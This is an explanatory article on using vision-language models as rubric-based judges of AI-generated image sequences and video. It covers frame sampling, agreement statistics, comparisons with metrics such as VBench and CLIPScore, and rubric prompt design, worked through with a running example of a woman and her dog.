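# Vision-language models as rubric-based judges of generated image sequences: prompt design, reliability and bias

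## What a vision-language judge does and why it is used

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People who build or compare video generators now often use a VLM as a judge by showing it frames from a generated video, giving it written criteria and asking for a score. The alternative is to pay people to watch the clips, which becomes slow and expensive when there are thousands of them.

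Suppose a generator (the model that makes the images or video) produces a short clip. Frame 1 shows a woman in a green coat with a dog, in front of a house with three windows. Frame 2, five seconds later, shows the same woman and dog, but the house has two windows and the coat has lost a button. A continuity supervisor on a film set would object to these changes, though most viewers would let the clip pass.

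A judge working on this clip receives the two frames in time order, a rubric and instructions. The rubric is a written set of criteria with a description of what each score means. Each criterion is one quality to be scored, such as whether the person looks the same in both frames. The instructions cover practical matters such as image order and answer format. The judge returns a score for each criterion, usually with a written reason. A good answer might be 5 out of 5 for the woman's identity, 4 for her clothing because a button is missing in frame 2, and 2 for the background because a window has disappeared. But the judge may overlook the button or attribute the missing window to camera movement, and two frames may not be enough to tell whether the camera moved.

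Working systems vary in what they give the judge. *CodingVBench* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave its judges the text prompt behind each video and eight timestamped frames, and asked whether the video did what the prompt requested. *TPD* (2026) asked its judge to check whether events happened at the right moment, and also told it which frame numbers counted as early and which as late.

### One sequence or two

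In pointwise scoring, the judge scores the clip of the woman and her dog on its own. In pairwise comparison, the judge also receives a second clip, perhaps from another generator given the same prompt, and picks the better one.

"Pair" can refer to two frames or two clips. Frames 1 and 2 form a frame pair, and the judge compares them as a step in the pointwise scoring of one sequence. In a pairwise comparison, the judge compares two such clips, with at least four frames in total, and answers "A", "B" or possibly "tie". This can hide a shared fault, because the judge can still name a winner if the house loses a window in both clips.

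Early work favoured pairwise comparison. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4V's scores had a correlation of 0.490 with human ratings, while its choices between two candidates matched people's 63.6% of the time, or 77.3% excluding ties. They concluded that judges were more reliable at comparing than at scoring, though the size of the gap cannot be measured by setting a correlation against a percentage. Better evidence comes from the weaker judges, Gemini, LLaVA and CogVLM, which gave most answers about 4 out of 5, so their scores did little to separate good answers from bad. Most of the material was also text answers about images, which are very different from generated video. Shortly before this study, Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, had applied written criteria to generated and edited images, asking a judge for both a rationale and a score.

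The advice may not hold for image sequences. In *Order Matters*, Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2026) tested two small judges of about 7 billion parameters on cooking sequences. The judges' scores for single sequences looked plausible. But when they had to choose between a correct sequence and a tampered one, without giving explanations, LLaVA-OneVision was right 64% of the time and LLaVA-Critic 43%. A version of LLaVA-OneVision with extra training for the task was right only 62% of the time when the only tampering was swapped steps. Ianaro and colleagues attribute these failures to the models' architecture and report the same failures in two larger models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B.

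That explanation fits poorly with a result from Zhu and colleagues, whose judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored each of ten videos above its time-reversed version. But reversing a whole event is a cruder change than swapping two steps of a recipe, so both findings can be true.

### Where older automatic measures fall short

Before VLM judges, most automatic evaluation computed a score from image features. The best-known example, CLIPScore, uses CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors (lists of numbers), and measures how closely an image's vector matches the direction of its prompt's vector. *TPD* describes the score for a video as the mean over its frames.

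Averaging the similarity scores of individual frames ignores their order. If frame 1 of the example scored 0.31 against its prompt and frame 2 scored 0.30, the clip would get 0.305 whether it was played forwards or backwards. Ianaro and colleagues make the same criticism of FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and does not change when the frames are shuffled. *TPD* points out that similarity scores also do not clearly distinguish a faint event from one that never happens in an otherwise well-rendered scene.

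CLIPScore carries little information even on single images. Ku and colleagues observe that any decent generator averages between 0.25 and 0.35. In their test on images made from text prompts, CLIPScore correlated with people's overall ratings at −0.09, while human raters correlated with one another at 0.47.

VBench was a serious attempt to do better. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *VBench*, split video quality into 16 dimensions and gave each its own measure. Several of these do look across time. For subject consistency, whose formula *VideoMark* (2025) writes out, a vision model called DINO turns every frame into a list of numbers. Each frame after the first is then compared with the first frame and with the one just before it:

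S = average over t = 2 … T of ½ (⟨d₁, dₜ⟩ + ⟨dₜ₋₁, dₜ⟩)

Here dₜ is the list for frame t, scaled to length 1, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the cosine similarity. With only two frames, both terms are the same, so the clip of the woman and her dog is scored by a single similarity. You could not tell from that number whether a window, a button or the light had changed, and it would be identical if the house had gained a window. The button might have almost no effect on the number, because the underlying models first shrink each frame to 224 × 224 pixels. A button 15 pixels across in a frame 1,920 pixels wide would shrink to less than two pixels across.

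Huang and colleagues tested four video generators of the time and found that VBench's scores correlated highly with human preferences on every dimension. They also warned that a static video can score well on the temporal measures, and added a separate measure of how much motion a clip contains.

Generators have improved since then, and the temporal measures no longer separate them well. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) ran VBench on videos from six newer generators. On a scale of 0 to 1, the best and worst generators differed by 0.031 on subject consistency, 0.019 on background consistency and 0.018 on motion smoothness. The four generators of 2023 differed by up to 0.060, 0.046 and 0.047 on the same measures, though with different prompts. *V2V-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in video editing, where generators performed alike on flickering, smoothness and aesthetics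 but differed more on measures that compared the result with the source video.

Inbasekar and colleagues then set VBench's overall ranking beside one built from 2,696 votes by seven people.

| Generator | Rank by people | Rank by VBench |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1 | 1 |
| Kling v2.6 Pro | 2 | 4 |
| Wan v2.2 A14B | 3 | 3 |
| LTX-2 | 4 | 5 |
| Hunyuan v1.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 6 | 6 |

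VBench ordered 11 of the 15 possible pairs of six generators the same way people did. Guessing would match people on 7.5 pairs on average. Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge, matched them on all 15.

Two of VBench's four errors matter little, because they fall among three generators that Inbasekar and colleagues treat as tied in the human vote. The other two place Wan v2.2 and Hunyuan above Kling, which people clearly preferred to both. Inbasekar and colleagues attribute the errors to the compressed temporal scores, but that can only be part of the explanation, because Kling did well on those measures. It had the lowest human-anatomy score of the six and a poor imaging-quality score, and with the temporal scores nearly level, the remaining measures determined the order. The comparison also comes from the makers of a rival benchmark, uses prompts chosen for that benchmark, and covers only six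 generators.

In a second test, Zhu and colleagues compared automated judgments of whether a video matches its prompt with human labels. Three people labeled 359 videos, some made by a pixel-based generator and others by AI coding agents that wrote animation programs. VBench judges the match with recognition models that detect a named action or object. For the prompt "baby waking up", an animated baby that woke and stretched scored 0 on VBench's action measure, while a photorealistic baby that stayed asleep scored 1. Overall, VBench's decisions matched the human labels 71.6% of the time, compared with 92.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 93.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

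Those last two figures make the judges look better than they are, because most of the videos were successes and a rule that accepts every video would have scored 88.6%. Of the pixel-based videos that people had marked as failed, VBench accepted 75.0%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 43.8% and GPT-6.1 Sol accepted 37.5%. The judges did much better than the recognition models, but each still accepted more than a third of the failed videos.

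### What the older measures still do well

They take little compute, since a small network can process each frame without a call to a large model. They are also repeatable, because the same frames and software give the same number, whereas a judge that samples its answers at random may return a different score on a second run. When Zhu and colleagues shifted the colours of ten videos without changing the action, VBench's action score stayed the same in all ten, while GPT-6.1 Sol's score changed in six, though its decision to accept or reject did not change in any. Some of VBench's stability is insensitivity, because its score also stayed the same in all ten videos where an edit had removed the contact that defined the action, such as an arrow reaching its target.

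A small scorer can beat a VLM judge on narrow questions. *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP-type models gave better feedback than open-source VLMs on image quality and on how well an image matched its prompt. This finding concerns single images and the open models of 2024, and GPT-4o was still the best judge on average.

### Three ways to measure agreement

A judge's quality depends on how well its scores match those of people, other judges or its own earlier run. Three statistics for measuring this agreement are common in the literature.

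**Spearman's rank correlation** compares two orderings. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. When there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. In the table above, the differences are 0, 2, 0, 1, 3 and 0, and their squares add up to 14. With n = 6, the correlation is 1 − 84/210 = 0.60. With so few items, a value that high would occur by chance fairly often (p = 0.21). Spearman's correlation also ignores the level of the scores, so a judge that gave every clip one point more than people did would still get a 1.

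**Cohen's kappa** measures how often two raters put items in the same category, corrected for chance agreement. Suppose a judge and a person each label 100 frame pairs as "consistent" or "inconsistent". Each uses "consistent" 90 times, and they give the same label to 84 of the pairs. Two raters who each chose "consistent" at random 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the pairs. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, so the judge and the person agree only slightly more than they would by chance.

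The effect is common. Zhu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 92–96% of their decisions about the animated videos, but Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for more than two raters, was only 0.34–0.42 because almost all of the videos had passed.

**Krippendorff's alpha** does a similar job for any number of raters. It handles missing ratings, and on a numerical scale it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters score three clips, and the first gives 5, 3 and 1 while the second gives 4, 3 and 2. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, so the observed disagreement is their average, 0.67. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from all six, which is 4. Alpha is then 1 − 0.67/4 = 0.83. If the second rater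 had given 2, 3 and 4 instead, the expected disagreement would still be 4, but the observed disagreement would be 6 and alpha would fall to −0.5.

People do not always agree with each other either. The seven annotators who ranked the six generators for Inbasekar and colleagues agreed on 66.9% of the comparisons they shared, with an alpha of 0.273. Their pooled votes still split the generators into three clearly separate groups, because errors on single clips partly cancel out over thousands of votes.

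## Choosing which frames the judge sees

The seven people who ranked the six generators watched whole clips, but Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that matched their ranking, received at most 32 frames of a clip at once. A judge can apply a rubric only to the frames it receives, so it will miss any fault that falls between them, however the criteria are worded. If the dog in the example clip has an extra leg for a fifth of a second between frames 1 and 2, a judge that gets only those two frames should give the dog full marks.

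### Which frames to compare

Comparing only the first and last frames takes the least compute. *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (2026) does this to measure colour drift, without a VLM. It sorts the hues of each frame into 180 bins and adds up the differences between the two histograms, so 0 means identical hues and 2 means no overlap. Comparing the first and last frames finds changes that last, such as the missing window, but misses the fifth leg, which appears and disappears in between.

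Comparing neighbouring frames has the opposite problem. The fifth leg shows up twice, once when it appears and once when it vanishes, but slow drift becomes almost invisible. *Custom Forcing* (2026) used DINO to compare a generated subject with reference images over 30 seconds of video. With a stripped-down version of the generator, the similarity fell steadily from 0.61 to 0.44, a loss of more than a quarter. It was measured over 12 equal stretches of the video, and the average fall from one stretch to the next was about 0.015. Between neighbouring frames at 24 frames per second (fps), the fall would be about 0.0002. A judge would have no reason to mark down any single pair, and the average score over all pairs would be nearly perfect.

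Comparing the first frame with each later one reveals drift that accumulates over the sequence. *SNF-Bench* (2026) does this for videos from a fixed camera, again without a VLM, by matching distinctive points in the first frame with the same points in later frames and measuring how far they have moved. *A²RD* (2026), a system for generating long videos, similarly shows a VLM labelled reference frames from earlier in the video beside a frame of the current scene, and asks whether the key objects have changed. This approach is weak when the reference is incomplete or faulty. If a man walks in at second three, the first frame has nothing to compare him with, and if the first frame contains an error, a correct later frame will look wrong.

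It also matters how the comparisons become one number. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) defines three versions, all built on image features. Endpoint drift compares the average of a subject's first four usable views with the average of its last four. Mean reference drift compares every view with the opening average, and worst-frame drift keeps only the largest deviation. Take a clip of 240 frames in which the dog's distance from its opening appearance is 0.02, except in the five frames with the extra leg, where it is 0.50. Endpoint drift is 0.02, mean drift is 0.03 and worst-frame drift is 0.50. Averaging has almost erased the fault. (The worst frame has its own drawback, since one bad measurement can decide the score.)

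The remaining option is to send a whole strip of frames in one request, as Zhu and colleagues and Inbasekar and colleagues both do. The judge can then compare any of the frames, but 16 frames make 120 pairs, and the score does not show which pairs it compared. No published test seems to have given one VLM judge the same videos under all four arrangements, so the case for each rests on reasoning like that above.

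### How often a short fault slips through

If a fault lasts L frames and can start anywhere in the clip, and the sampled frames sent to the judge are g frames apart, the chance that at least one of them shows the fault is about L/g, up to a maximum of 1. In a 240-frame clip, 32 evenly spaced frames are 7.5 frames apart, so a fault lasting 5 frames has a 5/7.5, or about 67%, chance of appearing in the sample. With 16 frames, the gap is 15 and the chance drops to 33%.

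The table extends this to other selections for a 240-frame clip at 24 fps. It omits small effects at the ends of the clip, except in the first row, which involves only the ends.

| Frames sent | Gap in frames | Chance of including a 5-frame fault |
|---|---|---|
| First and last only | 239 | under 1% |
| 8, including first and last | about 34 | 15% |
| 16 evenly spaced | 15 | 33% |
| 20 (2 fps) | 12 | 42% |
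| 32 evenly spaced | 7.5 | 67% |
| 40 (4 fps) | 6 | 83% |
| 80 (8 fps) | 3 | 100% |

Longer faults are much easier to catch. Sixteen evenly spaced frames will always include part of a fault that lasts one second (24 frames), and even eight will include part of it about 70% of the time.

These figures are upper limits, because a judge can receive the faulty frame and still miss the fault. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on generated videos with physical glitches that untrained viewers readily noticed. The model missed more than 74% of the faulty videos shown from an outside viewpoint and 90% of those shown through the actor's eyes. One faulty frame may also be too little evidence. A judge can spot an extra leg in a single frame but needs at least two frames to spot a flicker, and *Artifact-Bench* (2026) describes faults spread over several frames as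 harder for VLMs for this reason.

### Three sampling modes in WORLDJEN

Inbasekar and colleagues choose the frames according to the criterion being judged. Their judge answers questions about one criterion at a time, and each criterion belongs to one of three modes.

| Mode | Frames | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 32 across the clip | Following the prompt, amount of motion, composition, lighting, colour |
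| Sampled | 16 across the clip | Whether subjects, scenes and objects stay the same |
| Micro | Every fifth frame up to frame 60, about 12 in all | Smooth motion, flicker, inertia, physics, human anatomy |

The idea is sensible, but the allocation is odd. Colour harmony gets 32 frames, while the consistency criteria, which a continuity supervisor would care about, get 16. Inbasekar and colleagues consider 16 enough to catch a drifting identity or background at low cost. That is probably right for drift, but sampling 16 frames misses two out of three faults that last only five frames.

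The spacing formula also leaves out the end of the clip. In holistic mode, sample number i sits at frame ⌊i·T/32⌋, where T is the number of frames and i runs from 0 to 31. In a 240-frame clip the last sample is frame 232, so the judge never sees the final seven frames. In sampled mode it never sees the final 14, which is more than half a second at 24 fps. Slow drift has gone furthest by then, and the final frames show whether a prompt such as "she reaches the door" succeeded. Zhu and colleagues avoid this gap by always including the first and last frames. *Anti-Prompt* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does the same and samples four frames per second.

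Micro mode leaves a longer stretch of the video unseen. At 30 fps, its 12 frames cover only the first two seconds, where any fault lasting at least five frames will appear in one of them. The judge sees nothing after that, so it misses 60% of a five-second clip and 75% of an eight-second clip. If the woman grows a sixth finger in the fourth second, the frames for the human-anatomy criterion will not show it.

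Inbasekar and colleagues argue that motion and physics faults are most apparent at the start of an action, before the generator becomes consistent with itself, but they do not measure when faults occur. By contrast, *Helios* (2026), a paper on a generator of long videos, reports that drift rarely occurs at the beginning and that colour shift gets worse as a video goes on. Clips of five to eight seconds may behave differently, and a colour shift is not a physics error. Still, many physics errors can appear only once a particular event happens, such as a glass landing and breaking in the wrong way.

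The fixed window does have one advantage, which is that micro mode gives every generator the same two seconds even though Veo 3.1 Fast made clips of about eight seconds and the other five generators made clips of about five. In holistic mode, the frames are 0.25 seconds apart in Veo's clips and 0.16 seconds apart in the others, and Inbasekar and colleagues accept that the wider gaps may make Veo look better. None of their six ablations (tests that change one part of a system at a time) varied the frame selection. The whole system ranked the six generators as people did, but that is little evidence of whether these modes are better than any others.

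### A coarse look, then a closer one

*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses frames differently. Generators in this benchmark must produce clips of five to ten seconds that show a process, such as a toy car driving through a maze. The judge, again Gemini 3 Flash, reviews each clip in two passes.

In the first pass it sees the whole clip at 2 fps and decides how far the task got. In the second it looks for broken rules, such as the car passing through a wall. This pass starts at 4 fps, but the judge sees only ten frames at a time, and each window shares one frame with the next. A ten-second clip gives 40 frames and so five windows, with a full window spanning 2.25 seconds. The judge comments on each window and lists any frames that need a closer look. The system then samples the video around those frames at 8 fps and asks again. A final request, with text and no images, merges the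 comments into a count of violations, and the benchmark multiplies the results of the two passes. (One appendix gives 2 fps and eight-frame windows for the second pass. The main text and the implementation details both give 4 fps and ten.)

The instructions forbid the judge to report a collision that it has only inferred from the frames on either side of a gap. If it suspects one, it must list both frames for closer inspection. This is better than having the judge confidently describe something it never saw.

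This is also one of the few designs tested against human judgments. He and colleagues collected rankings of generated videos from four annotators and turned them into more than 1,100 preferences between two videos. The full method agreed with 73.2% of them. Agreement fell to 69.5% without the finer second look and to 68.3% without the ten-frame window. Those drops amount to about 40 and 54 of 1,100 pairs, so both parts probably help, but the difference between them is too small to say which helps more. The absolute figures are somewhat inflated because He and colleagues had removed the pairs on which two annotators contradicted each other. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5-mini reduced agreement more than either change, to 64.3%.

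The closer look depends on the first pass finding something. At 4 fps, a five-frame fault in a 24 fps clip has a 17% chance of falling entirely between two sampled frames. If it leaves no trace in either frame, the judge has no reason to flag the interval. *Verify What Matters* (2026) has the same dependence. Its judge scans an overview of the clip for suspect intervals, then inspects the first three the scan returned, regardless of confidence, at 8 fps with half a second of padding on each side. It does not closely inspect the fourth interval, even if that interval contains a serious fault.

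*Artifact-Aware Evaluation for High-Quality Video Generation* (2026) samples frames more densely where there is a lot of motion. This works better for catching warped limbs than for catching a window that disappears from a still background.

### Whether a higher frame rate helps

Judges mostly don't improve steadily as the frame rate goes up, despite what the table above suggests. *RoboJudge* (2026) tested judges on generated robot videos. GPT-5.5 had an overall correlation of 0.620 at 2 fps, 0.618 at 4 fps and 0.620 at 8 fps. The correlation for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B rose from 0.363 at 2 fps to 0.401 at 4 fps, but didn't improve further at 8 fps.

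*VideoScore2* (2025) found that its trained judge became less accurate as the frame rate rose, from 44.4% at 2 fps to 43.1% at 4 fps and 40.0% at 8 fps. It attributes the decline to noise from redundant frames. *Omni-Judge* (2026) found that frame rate had an irregular effect on Qwen3-Omni, whose reasoning version judged video quality best at 3 fps. One suggested cause is that Qwen3-Omni was trained at low frame rates to save computation, so densely sampled frames differ from its training data.

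Two other tests varied the frame rate, but neither shows whether seeing more frames makes the judge more accurate. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) reports that the average accuracy credited to six closed-source video generators rose from 34.9% at 2 fps to 37.2% at 4 fps and 37.6% at 8 fps. The generators got higher marks when the judge saw more frames, but those marks were not necessarily fairer. The number of visual tokens (the units in which a model processes images) also rose, from about 4,500 to 9,000 and then 12,200 for a five-second video with Qwen3.5-27B. *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026) samples at 8 fps to keep short-lived defects and found that its scores barely moved at 4 or 2 fps. This could mean either that the judge catches such defects at every rate or that it misses them at every rate.

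More frames seem to help when the judge would otherwise see very few. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) used a VLM's feedback to train a generator on 49-frame clips. The generator scored 50.83 on the benchmark VBench-2.0 when the VLM saw two frames of each clip, and 55.38 when it saw ten. Beyond ten, the VLM's responses hardly changed. *Diffusion-DRF* warns against assuming the same for longer videos.

None of these tests separates short faults from long ones, so they do not contradict the arithmetic. If most faults in a test set last a second or more, 2 fps already includes them, and further frames only make the strip longer. That would also explain why He and colleagues gained from extra frames aimed at a suspected fault. This is a guess that needs testing on faults of known duration.

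For some faults, a higher frame rate may not help. *Time Blindness* (2025) used videos in which a shape is visible only through change between frames. People identified about 95% of the shapes at 20 fps and none at 1 fps. GPT-4o and three Qwen models identified none at any rate up to 30 fps. Those models are old and the videos were puzzles, but the result shows that a model can receive every frame and still fail to detect the motion.

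### Resolution, layout and labels

With a fixed budget, sending sharper frames means sending fewer of them. Zhu and colleagues shrink each frame so that its longer side is at most 448 pixels, while Inbasekar and colleagues send frames at full size. A frame 1,920 pixels wide has about 18 times as many pixels as its 448-pixel version, so one full-size frame uses roughly as much of the budget as 18 small ones if usage is proportional to pixel count. The woman's missing button, 15 pixels across in the original, would be about 3.5 pixels across in the small version. Small frames were adequate for Zhu and colleagues because they asked whether an event had happened, but they are poorly suited to checking a detail the size of a button.

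*Artifact-Bench* notes that a small faulty region can get lost when the model compresses the image into visual tokens, so even full-size frames don't guarantee that the judge will detect it. Inbasekar and colleagues cite resolution as one reason their judge beat VBench, but the two systems differ in almost everything else. No published test seems to vary resolution alone for a VLM judge of generated video. The nearest evidence comes from video question answering. In *Meta-Video* (2026), with four frames per video, InternVL3.5-4b scored 0.9 higher on one question set when each frame was split into up to 12 high-resolution tiles instead of being kept as a single tile.

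Frames can go to the judge as separate images or combined into one image as a grid. A grid is convenient for models that accept only one image, but in a 4 × 4 grid each frame gets a sixteenth of the area. *Do Current Video LLMs Have Strong OCR Abilities?* (2024) found that models read text in videos much more accurately when they received ten frames one at a time than when the frames were joined into one image. To check continuity, however, the judge has to see at least two frames together.

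A pairwise comparison also requires choosing how to present frames from two clips. *MVU-Eval* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about several videos. The model scored 51.9 when the videos were separate video inputs, 45.2 when they were sets of 32 images, and 44.6 when they were joined into one long video with black frames between them. The input format could easily affect a judge too, though question answering is a different task.

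Most of these systems also label the frames. He and colleagues label each frame with its time and its frame number in the original video. Song and colleagues require the judge to cite frame numbers for its observations before it scores, so a person can check them. Without times, the judge cannot distinguish a coat that changed colour over five seconds, perhaps as the sun went down, from one that changed within a tenth of a second. Labels also show which frame came first, and frame order can itself affect the judgment.

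The benefit of frame labels for judging generated video remains untested. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) comes closest, as it compares plain and numbered 4 × 4 grids of frames. Nine models described short animations of moving triangles. In some of the animations, people see the triangles as acting with intentions. When the frames were numbered, five more of the nine models ranked the types of animation by intention in the expected order, but the median for the whole group did not change.

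## Writing the criteria and the prompt

Frame labels are a small part of the text that reaches the judge with the images. A first attempt at the whole text might look like this:

> You are an expert film critic. Here are two frames from an AI-generated video. Rate the consistency and quality of the video from 1 to 10 and explain your answer.

A judge could give the clip of the woman and her dog an 8 because the frames look alike and are well lit, or a 3 because a window disappears from the house. Either score would follow the instructions, which combine consistency and quality in one score, don't define the difference between a 7 and an 8, and don't specify whether the woman was meant to move.

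### The parts of a rubric prompt

The judge first needs to know what each image is. For a frame pair, that means which frame came first, how far apart the two are, and that both come from one video. This is easy to get wrong. *Human-Aligned MLLM Judges for Fine-Grained Image Editing Evaluation* (Liu, Weingord and colleagues, 2026) compares three prompts for judging edited images. Two supply the original image, the edited image and the editing instruction, but tell the judge to compare the edited image with a "ground truth image" that is not among the inputs. Only the third correctly names the original.

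Leaving images out can also help. To score how natural and undistorted an image looks, Ku and colleagues send the judge only the generated image, because the other inputs might confuse it. In contrast, He and colleagues add the picture the video started from and, for some tasks, a reference for the correct result, which is useful when a task such as a maze has a known solution.

The prompt should also specify what should change and what should stay the same. In the editing prompt of Ku and colleagues' VIEScore, the judge sees the original and edited images and gives one score for how well the edit succeeded and another for over-editing, or how far it went beyond the request. If the instruction was to make a woman's coat red and the result is a red coat on a different woman, the edit succeeded but also went too far, and a single combined score would not distinguish the two.

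A frame pair has much the same structure as an image edit, with frame 1 as the original and the action in the video prompt as the edit. But an edit should leave the rest of the image alone, while five seconds of video will move shadows, fur and leaves even when nothing has gone wrong, so the prompt has to allow for these changes. Edits are also hard to judge. In Ku and colleagues' tests, scores from GPT-4V, Gemini and LLaVA matched human ratings least closely on edits made from text instructions and edits that inserted a particular subject. GPT-4o did better on edits confined to a marked region, where its overall scores correlated with human ratings at 0.477, compared with 0.498 between human raters.

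Criteria need clear boundaries so that one fault doesn't lower several scores. Liu and colleagues score "alignment" (whether the changes match the instruction) separately from "completeness" (whether every requested change is there). In their third prompt, they tell the judge to ignore completeness when scoring alignment.

Each score level needs a description of what the judge would see. Liu and colleagues' prompts use a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which doesn't specify what a 5 looks like. *Vision2Code* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code to recreate an image, has a more concrete scale. A 4 means a strong recreation with minor issues, and a 2 means a partial one with important errors. Its prompt also includes an instruction not to dwell on small cosmetic differences, which is sensible for a chart but wrong for a continuity check, where small differences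 like the missing button matter.

Many prompts don't specify what the judge should do when it cannot see something. The prompt used by Inbasekar and colleagues has no "cannot tell" option, and one of their examples suggests that it needs one. In the clip, a dragon lord lunges, stops and strikes a stone floor with a sword. One question on physical mechanics is whether the sparks start where the sword hits the floor, but the judge receives only about the first two seconds for this criterion. Six evenly spaced frames in the paper place the impact about 40% of the way through the clip, which would be 3.2 seconds into Veo's eight-second version. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, still gave Veo 4.7 out of 5. If the timing is right, part of that score is for events outside the footage it received.

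If the program drops "cannot tell" answers, a generator that blurs every hand will lose no marks for bad hands. It is safer to count these answers and report them beside the score.

Finally, the prompt specifies an output format, usually JSON, a structured text format that a program can read. A model can follow the format and still give useless scores, as BLIP-2, an older model that Ku and colleagues tried, did by scoring everything zero. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) excluded LLaVA-OneVision-7B because it returned zero for every kind of error in every clip, and InternVL3-8B because it found no errors in any video. Testing a judge on a few frame pairs with obvious faults would reveal such problems before the real scoring starts.

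Ku and colleagues found that adding a worked example with images to the prompt often made a model's scores agree less with human ratings. With one example, the correlation between GPT-4o's overall scores and human ratings fell from 0.404 to 0.377, and on visual quality it fell from 0.340 to 0.117. GPT-4V also got worse, while Gemini Pro's overall result barely changed. These are older models judging single images, and newer ones may handle examples better.

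### A full prompt for the running example

Suppose the generator's prompt had the woman bend down to stroke her dog in front of a fixed camera. A more precise version of the judge's prompt could then be:

> Check continuity between two frames of one AI-generated video. Image A is the frame at 0.0 seconds and image B is the frame at 5.0 seconds. They are not competing versions, so do not choose between them.
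>
> The generator received this request: "A woman in a green coat stands outside a house with her dog. She bends down to stroke the dog. The camera does not move."
>
> Expect changes in the pose and expression of the woman and the dog, and in the folds, shadows, hair and fur that move with them. Everything else should stay the same, including the number and position of countable parts such as fastenings, doors and windows.
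>
> Score four criteria separately:
> 1. Woman: face, hair and build.
> 2. Clothing: garments, colours and fastenings.
> 3. Dog: size, colour and markings.
> 4. Background: buildings, objects and light.
>
> Report each difference under one criterion only. Ignore beauty and sharpness.
>
> 5 = no difference beyond the expected changes.
> 4 = one small difference that a viewer would notice only by comparing the frames.
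> 3 = several small differences, or one that an attentive viewer would notice while watching.
> 2 = a major part has appeared, disappeared or changed.
> 1 = a different person, outfit, animal or place.
>
> If a pose, an object, blur or the edge of the frame hides a detail in either image, list it as hidden and do not lower the score for it. If the place where a detail belongs is in plain view but the detail is missing, count that as a difference. If the camera has moved, report this under Background and treat anything outside the frame as hidden. If you cannot see enough to score a criterion, write null as its score.
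>
> Return only a JSON list with one entry per criterion, in this form: {"criterion": "...", "image_A": "...", "image_B": "...", "hidden": "...", "score": 1 to 5 or null}. Describe the relevant details of each image under image_A and image_B.

The prompt no longer casts the judge as a film critic, because that role might encourage it to reward attractive lighting. The sentence about competing versions is meant to stop the judge from treating the task as a pairwise comparison. Telling the judge that the camera should be still makes it harder to explain away the missing window as camera movement. The plain-view rule similarly makes it harder to assume that the missing button is behind a fold. The one-criterion rule prevents the judge from deducting marks twice for the same fault.

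The line about countable parts directs the judge's attention without giving the answer away. Someone who had already watched the clip might write "check whether a window is missing". The judge would probably find the missing window, but that result wouldn't show how well it handles clips nobody has checked. *VideoArgus* (2026) guards against this by having a model write the rubric from the input alone, before any video exists. It then uses the same frozen rubric for every generator's attempt at that input.

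The judge may still overlook the missing button, but the mistake is now easier to diagnose. If it describes four buttons in both images, it has misread image B. If it describes four buttons in A and three in B but still gives her clothing a 5, it has misapplied the scale.

### Few broad criteria or many narrow ones

Four criteria is a modest number. Ku and colleagues split two broad aspects, whether the image meets its conditions and whether it looks real, into narrower scores. For an image that must combine two given objects, the judge gives five scores: how well the image matches the prompt, how closely each of the two objects resembles the one given, how natural the scene looks and how free it is of distortion.

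Liu and colleagues go further, with twelve factors for image editing.

| Category | Factors |
|---|---|
| Image preservation | Unchanged regions, global consistency, identity |
| Edit quality | Scale, spatial relationships, texture, image quality, colour and lighting, seamlessness |
| Instruction fidelity | Alignment, completeness, plausibility |

The preservation factors apply most directly to image sequences. The missing window counts as a failure to preserve unchanged regions, and a new face on the woman would count as a failure to preserve identity.

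To validate the factors, Liu and colleagues had 25 people rate 20 edits each, so that each of 100 edits made by gpt-image-1 received five ratings. GPT-5-mini then rated the same edits on the same seven-point scale. Liu and colleagues report close alignment, based mainly on average scores of 5.65 for people and 6.24 for GPT-5-mini. Averages can be close even when the judge gives high scores to the wrong edits, and their comparisons of individual edits show much weaker agreement.

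| Prompt given to GPT-5-mini | Within one point of people | Spearman correlation | Same preference as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line per factor | 79.2% | 0.206 | 44% |
| Score levels described for each factor | 77.5% | 0.195 | 40% |
| Separate prompt per category, with detailed guidance | 77.6% | 0.267 | 52% |

The last column covers only pairs of edits whose human scores differed by more than two points, so these should have been easy choices. Guessing would give 50%. Ties may account for some of the errors, because a judge that gives both edits a 6 has not chosen either. The first column looks better than it is, since most human averages were between 5 and 6.5 and a judge that answered 6 every time would probably do about as well.

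Describing the score levels for each factor did not improve any of the three overall figures. In the main text, Liu and colleagues favour the shortest prompt, which had the lowest average error, but in an appendix they credit the longest with the closest alignment because its scores correlated most strongly with people's. The longest prompt did especially well on some factors that matter for continuity. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.130 with the shortest prompt to 0.384 with the longest on unchanged regions, and from 0.006 to 0.240 on identity, although it fell from 0.236 to 0.105 on spatial relationships. The reason for these differences is hard to identify because the longest prompt splits the factors across three requests, adds guidance on what to examine and avoids the mistaken reference to a ground truth image.

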